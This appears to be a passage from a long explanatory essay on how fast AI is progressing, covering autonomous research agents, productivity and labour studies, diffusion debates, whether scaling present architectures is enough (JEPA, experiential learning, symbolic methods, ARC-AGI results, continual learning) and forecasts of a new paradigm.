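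The agents did all the engineering without human help, but had problems with judgement. They began with ideas close to the original authors', but rejected them after tests on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Automatic reviewers found many of the faults that human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the experiments, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

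Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the alternative, blind peer review, is unreliable too. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

### How these findings fit together

AI can be very valuable to researchers even if it can't finish a project alone. Suppose a project takes a researcher ten days of coding and ten days of choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project takes 10.8 days instead of 20, so research goes 1.85 times as fast. An agent working alone would do the same coding but choose a poor experiment, so its paper would not be useful.

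The studies also used different models and measures. Kirgis and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Epoch AI's main test used Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's researchers had unreleased models that finished training between July and October, far more computing power, and years of knowledge about their own systems. METR's estimate concerns progress on well-specified tasks, where faster engineering should help most, so nearly doubling the rate at which benchmark scores rise need not double the rate of original ideas.

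In the 20-day example, even instant coding could only double the pace, because ten days of other work would remain. Going much faster would require AI to make the kind of judgements it got wrong in the autonomous tests. METR saw no significant limit to further progress over the next 12 months, and some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. But it changed its mind about possible limits several times as it received more data, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Autonomous agents can get far in mathematics when they have a reliable way to check their results, but AI research programmes often have no reliable way to check whether their questions were worth asking.

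### Productivity, jobs and growth

Controlled studies of productivity give mixed results. *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems customer-support workers solved per hour by about 15%, with most of the benefit going to less experienced workers. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Their misjudgment is a reason to be cautious about the 12-fold estimate from Anthropic's staff, though the staff were using far better models.

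By February 2026, METR (2026) had evidence that newer models do speed developers up. The size of the effect was unclear because some developers didn't want to work without AI, as the trial required, so they refused to take part or held back certain tasks. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than it measured.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found in American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 1% in Denmark. Both findings could be right, because employers can stop hiring beginners while keeping existing staff. But the studies cover years when people mostly used chatbots,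 before agents could finish tasks that take a professional a day.

For the economy as a whole, Daron Acemoglu offered a simple estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). If AI can profitably take on tasks worth 4.6% of output within ten years, and saves 14.4% of their cost, then total productivity rises by

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.66% over the decade. Both inputs now look low. If AI instead cut costs by half on tasks worth 20% of output, the gain would be 10%, or about 1% a year. This would be a major economic event and still nowhere near Cotra's threshold. The formula only covers doing existing tasks more cheaply, so it leaves out new products and faster scientific discovery, the main reasons anyone expects explosive growth.

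No large economy has come close to growing at 20% or 30% a year. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing what KSL described as potentially the largest stock offering ever, but such valuations reflect investors' hopes for one company's future profits. Income can shift to AI companies without the economy growing much faster.

### How fast can AI spread?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's economic effects will take decades even if the models keep improving. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Their main precedent is electric power. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after owners redesigned buildings and production lines around many small motors, which took about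 40 years.

They expect AI to face similar delays. Hospitals and banks need evidence that a system is reliable, and regulators add further requirements. Some lessons can be learned only through real-world use, where mistakes can have serious consequences. Early adoption may also look more impressive than it is. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a technology can be both normal and important. Over several decades, AI could still meet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle definition.

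Both also worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, presents the results in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* as a test of whether AI is close to automating its own development.

Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people often adopt AI before their institutions approve it, since a doctor or lawyer can consult a chatbot on an ordinary phone. Electric motors needed new wiring and buildings, whereas much AI runs over existing connections. A sufficiently capable system might also do some of the slow work of adoption, such as rewriting old software or training staff.

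METR's findings at Anthropic add to this reply. An AI developer can use a new model as soon as it works, without waiting for customers or regulators, so slow adoption elsewhere does little to delay research. The resulting models could become much more capable while most businesses were still learning to use the old ones. Clinical trials and factories would still be necessary, but the decades-long forecast would depend on what those models could do.

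The two camps later narrowed their disagreement. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed soon. They still disagreed about how likely that is.

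## Can scaling present architectures reach transformative capability?

People who argue about whether "scaling is enough" often have different claims in mind. There are at least four:

- More compute is enough, even if methods stay as they are.
- Transformers are enough, if developers keep finding better ways to train and run them.
- Deep learning is enough, but it may need a different network or training objective from today's language models.
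- Deep learning has to be combined with something else, such as explicit symbolic rules.

Evidence against one claim may not weaken the others. For example, much of the progress since 2023 came from reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought. This counts against the view that only compute matters, but people who trust transformers and better training would have expected it.

Most sceptics are also talking about human-level intelligence or AGI, not transformative AI. Yann LeCun, for instance, expects language models to become more useful wherever writing code helps (The News International, *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). If AI research is one of those areas, language models could have very large effects without reaching human level.

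### Where the main figures stand

Few people still argue that more compute alone would be enough, and Dario Amodei comes closest. In 2017 he proposed what he calls the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which holds that compute, data, training time and an objective that keeps benefiting from scale matter far more than clever techniques. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* discusses how the hypothesis applies to reinforcement learning. Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. But his hypothesis allows for new objectives, and much of the improvement in Anthropic's recent models came from better methods, so he fits best with those who think transformers with better training will be enough.

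Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, belongs in this group too. In spring 2026 he described himself as "70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to the trade magazine R&D World. In September he suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to GPT-6 Astra, Live Science reports. By AGI he means a system that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer, even if it still fails at some basic ones. He is betting on one architecture for text, speech and images, and he said an upcoming model came from about two years of research. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki also expects large gains from better pretraining but does not commit to the transformer.

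The position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is less clear. He has bet that there is an undiscovered architecture that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, the networks they replaced in most language work. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as an admission that scaling will not lead to AGI. But Altman claimed only that a better architecture exists, which is compatible with transformers reaching AGI more slowly.

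LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and Richard Sutton are looking for a different kind of deep learning. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and thinks the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants agents that learn by acting.

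François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus want to add symbolic parts to neural networks. But after GPT-6 Astra's release, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

### The case that present methods are enough

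Supporters of scaling point to its record. In a January 2026 essay, which Lockwood quotes on a personal website, Amodei wrote that AI's cognitive abilities had shown a "smooth, unyielding increase" behind the swings in public mood. Lockwood comments that this reinterprets scaling laws as jagged up close and smooth from a distance, much as people reinterpreted Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, so that it would still hold. Marcus argues that scaling laws are only observations, like Moore's law, which stopped holding. In an October 2025 keynote, he cited Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as signs that returns from scaling were diminishing. In the following year, however, base models improved faster than before and language models settled famous open problems, which counts against his reading.

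Models have also acquired abilities that critics had called out of reach. In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023, ChatGPT answered such questions correctly. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, notes that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. These cases show that sceptics put the limits in the wrong place, but they don't show that there are no limits. Optimists also failed to predict which abilities would arrive when.

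The third argument is that present models may only need to be good enough to help find whatever is missing, which would make the choice of architecture matter less. Altman suggested using AI to look for his breakthrough, and Pachocki thinks "an avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He draws an analogy with mathematics, where OpenAI's models went from achieving little to achieving a great deal within one upgrade, and adds that deep learning researchers have a long history of missing simple ideas for years.

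The analogy is imperfect, as Pachocki partly concedes, because deep learning relies more on experiments. An agent can check a proof on one computer, but a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and only an expensive run would reveal this. When Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method, their methods fell well short of a recent human one. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Amodei says that AI is starting to improve itself but not yet autonomously.

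### Predicting representations instead of pixels or words

LeCun's main objection is that a generative model has to predict every detail, including those that are unpredictable. Suppose the next frame of a video has 10 pixels that depend on where a car is going, and 1,000 pixels of leaves that flicker black or white at random. If white is 1 and black is −1, the best guess for a leaf pixel is grey, with a squared error of 1. A model that can predict neither the car nor the leaves has a total error of 1,010. A model that predicts the car perfectly still has an error of 1,000, so learning the only predictable part of the frame reduces its error by only about 1%.

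His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns each frame into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a second network predicts the representation of the next frame. Training minimises

error = ‖predictor(encoder(x), a) − encoder(y)‖

where x is what the model has seen, y is what comes next, and a is the action taken in between, if there was one. The encoder can leave out the leaves, so the whole error now concerns things that the model can learn. It could also cheat by giving every frame the same representation, which would bring the error to zero without learning anything. Developers have to prevent this, for example by computing the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. A JEPA alone cannot produce a video or a sentence, because nothing turns its representations back into pixels or words. It learns by prediction, but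 it isn't a generative model.

The best evidence for the approach is *V-JEPA 2* (2025), by Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta. They trained a JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to learn how actions change a scene. A person supplies a picture of the goal. The software tries many action sequences in the model, picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal's representation, carries out its first action, and then plans again.

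In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, robot arms controlled by V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot actions, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box. Cosmos, a world model that generates video frames, needed about four minutes to plan each action, while V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds. There were only ten attempts per task in each laboratory, and V-JEPA 2 was sensitive to the camera's position.

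These results support LeCun's objective for short physical tasks. They are weak evidence about mathematics or programming, where most tokens are not random and developers can score an answer without reproducing every detail. V-JEPA 2 is also a transformer, so its success is not evidence against transformers. A generative model can also serve as a world model, as Othello-GPT's internal board showed on a small scale. Google DeepMind announced plans in 2025 for large generative models that simulate the world, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

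LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to develop world models. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l'ambition d'une IA qui comprend le monde*, the company has since taken a softer line, presenting world models as a complement to language models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that May preprints from LeCun's circle supported the JEPA training target but found current models brittle.

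### Learning from experience

Sutton objects that language models learn from what people wrote rather than from what happens when they act. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton argue that learning from human data cannot take a system far beyond human knowledge, and that agents should learn from long streams of their own actions and the consequences. One of their examples is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

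Developers already do this when they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Sutton's objection still partly holds, because this learning takes place mostly where a verifier exists and stops when the developer releases the model.

Sutton's criticism of language models is consistent with his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), although R&D World describes him as having reversed course. The essay argued that methods which exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge, and a system trained on human text relies on human knowledge. Sutton praised Marcus for arguing "again and again" for the limits of language models, but Marcus favors built-in symbolic rules, which *The Bitter Lesson* warns against.

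In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who masters competitive programming through 10,000 hours of practice, but does less well in a later career than a student who practised for 100 hours.

Driving illustrates the gap between how much experience people and AI systems need to learn a skill. One driver, writing in Transformer, had to log 50 supervised hours for a Florida licence, which would be 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation. The comparison overstates people's advantage, since a learner driver already has 16 years of experience of the physical world and Waymo needs a lower accident rate than a licence requires. Evolution may also have helped people learn to drive.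 Sutskever counters that people learn mathematics and programming quickly too, and evolution had no time to prepare them for either.

A pretrained language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, so it may be fairer to compare how quickly a trained model and an adult learn something new to both.

### ARC-AGI and efficient learning

Chollet's tests attempt this comparison. He holds that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and that high scores on familiar tasks may reflect only how much training the system received. His ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn anything people can, as efficiently as they do.

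ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts a system into small games without stating the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Each level earns

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The baseline is the second-best of ten first-time players, so a typical person would score below 100%, although people between them solved all 135 environments.

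The table gives results with the benchmark's standard software and with the developer's own settings. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Reported | Standard software | Developer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
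| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The two columns differ mainly in memory. With the standard software, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The developer's settings also preserve its reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Chollet considers settings fair if they are available to all customers and were not made for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Software written for particular games, however, may not work on others. With a hand-made setup, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the setup's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

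ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. By this measure, the gap in learning efficiency closed about six months after the test's release, at least for models running with their developers' settings.

However, the measure counts only actions in the game, not the reasoning between them, and doesn't account for how much a model practiced on similar games in training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than the predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are consistent with Opus 5 having trained on similar puzzles, but they don't show what data Anthropic used.

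ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games are closed and deterministic. Its earlier test, ARC-AGI-2, also leaves little room for improvement. According to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition using open-source models without internet access, scoring 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning 24.03%. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

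### Are symbolic parts needed?

Chollet wants to combine deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that solve a given problem. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* describes a design in which neural networks extract reusable pieces of program and store them in a library. For a new problem, a network suggests promising pieces and a symbolic search assembles them. A program six pieces long, built from a library of 200, has 6.4 × 10¹³ possible combinations. If the network narrows each choice to five pieces, 15,625 remain. The system adds useful new pieces to the library as it works.

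Marcus's argument for symbols goes back to experiments he published in 1998. He trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones such as 0110, which end in 0. When given an odd number, the network tended to output 0 as the last digit, because nothing in training had taught it to produce a 1 there. A symbolic rule such as "output = input" works for any number. Marcus thinks current models fail outside their training data for the same reason.

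Some evidence suggests that adding symbolic search to a neural system can improve it. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a system without neural networks that searches for short programs to explain a puzzle's examples. It scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it reached 31.53%, higher than either alone. But Claude Opus 5 scores 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, so the best argument for the symbolic system is now its low cost.

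GPT-6 Astra complicates the dispute. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand of its own, and used them to plan. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, finds this "extraordinarily vindicating" but thinks the key question is how robust the ability is. If symbols that a model writes for itself count, he was right that symbols matter, but the result does not show that developers have to build them in. The same applies to agents that write and run code, because a code interpreter is a symbolic system and a language model that uses one is already a hybrid of sorts.

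Marcus also cites AlphaFold 3 as his favourite AI system because it is so specialised. AlphaFold 3 generates structures by diffusion, so this example supports the case for narrow tools more than the case for symbolic ones. Marcus does not think Astra is close to AGI. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that in September Marcus estimated Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI.

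### Learning after deployment

Several of these objections involve the practical question of whether a system can keep learning once people are using it. A new employee is of limited use in the first week but improves for months. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so it can use on Tuesday what it learned on Monday only if that information is in its context.

Giving the model a better record of its earlier work is the easiest remedy, and it can be surprisingly effective. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score to keeping the model's earlier reasoning and condensing old context. The winners of ARC Prize's 2026 paper award went further and gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code. Neither method changes the model's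 parameters.

Notes may not be enough for every skill. In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, writing down what went wrong, and handing the notes to the next student. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes were.

A second remedy is to keep training the model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how the leading entries in the 2025 competition used test-time training, in which the system adjusts its parameters on the puzzle it is about to solve. The company behind the code editor Cursor reported in 2025 that it was retraining its autocomplete model on users' reactions and producing new versions within hours. One such model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. But autocompletion is a narrow task with hundreds of millions of reactions a day to learn from, while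 a system learning one office's habits might get a few corrections a week.

When networks train for a long time on changing tasks, new learning can overwrite old, and the networks can lose the capacity to learn. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which required telling two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear classifier. Regularly resetting a small share of little-used units prevented the decline. This is a modest change to the training algorithm, which suggests that solving the loss of learning capacity, at least, does not require abandoning deep learning.

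None of these systems has shown that it can improve at a varied job over months the way a person does. Giving present models better software for notes and search may be enough to fix this. If the parameters have to change instead, developers will need a new training method, and LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever will have been at least partly right.

### What surveys and forecasts say

In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the survey that sceptics cite most. It had 475 respondents, mostly academics, and 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, as quoted in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*.

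It is unclear which claim the 76% rejected. A respondent who took "scaling up" to mean only adding compute could agree with them and still expect transformers with better training to succeed, which is close to Brockman's view. The question also didn't ask when AGI might arrive, and the answers predate most of the evidence in this debate, including all ARC-AGI-3 results.

A researcher can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect AGI within decades, if they assume that someone will find what is missing. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. In 2025, experts on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave, on average, roughly a one-in-four chance to the fastest of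 three scenarios for AI progress by 2030.

### How long would a new paradigm take?

Scott Alexander argued in May 2026 that the wait might be short. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* grants for the sake of argument that language models can never become AGI, and asks how long a replacement would take. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years can expect to last about T more. In the usual version,

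P(no new paradigm within t years) = T / (T + t)

Transformers were nine years old in 2026, and Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which made it 16. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Chance that a successor has arrived | As important as transformers | As important as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
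| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander emphasises the top row. Even someone convinced that AGI needs another breakthrough on this scale should see a 25% chance of getting it within three to five years, about as soon as believers in language models expect AGI. The lower rows follow from the same formula and are much less alarming, but he argues only that needing a new paradigm is no reason to dismiss the risk.

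The 25% depends on how often new paradigms arrive, and the history is too short to establish that rate. Alexander's list has four advances of at least this size: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, deep learning in 2010 and transformers in 2017. That is about one every 17 years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another within three years is 16%. Counting only the period since 2010 gives one every eight years and a chance of 31%. The list also omits backpropagation, the standard method for training multi-layer networks, which became widely known in 1986. Including it would raise the 16% to 20%. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but all of these counts put the chance roughly between one in six and one in three.

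A weaker point is the assumption that one new paradigm will be enough, and that it will be the right one. If a new paradigm arrives every eight years on average, the chance of at least one within five years is 46%, but the chance of at least two is 13%. The second figure is more relevant if AGI needs both JEPA-style world models and a way to learn on the job.

Getting the most out of a new method also takes time. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that most of this time went into scaling up, and that because developers have already done this, they could immediately give a new method enormous amounts of compute. This seems plausible for methods that run well on existing chips. Still, LeCun proposed his JEPA-based design in 2022, and three years later its best robot result was moving cups and boxes.

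The number of researchers has grown quickly, and Alexander expects AI to speed up the search further. Chollet has suggested that success can also slow it. In an older podcast remark, he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years because language models drew attention away from everything else (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). LeCun's billion dollars suggests that alternatives can now attract funding, though the largest developers spend far more.

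Alexander's last argument is that new paradigms tend to take over when old ones stop improving with scale. If language models stalled, developers would try existing alternatives, and after a few months of confusion progress would continue at about the old pace. Extrapolating from current models would then work even if those models never became AGI. This assumes that a stall would be easy to notice. If the models lack the ability to learn a job over several months, loss could still keep falling and benchmark scores rising, and developers would have little reason to look elsewhere.
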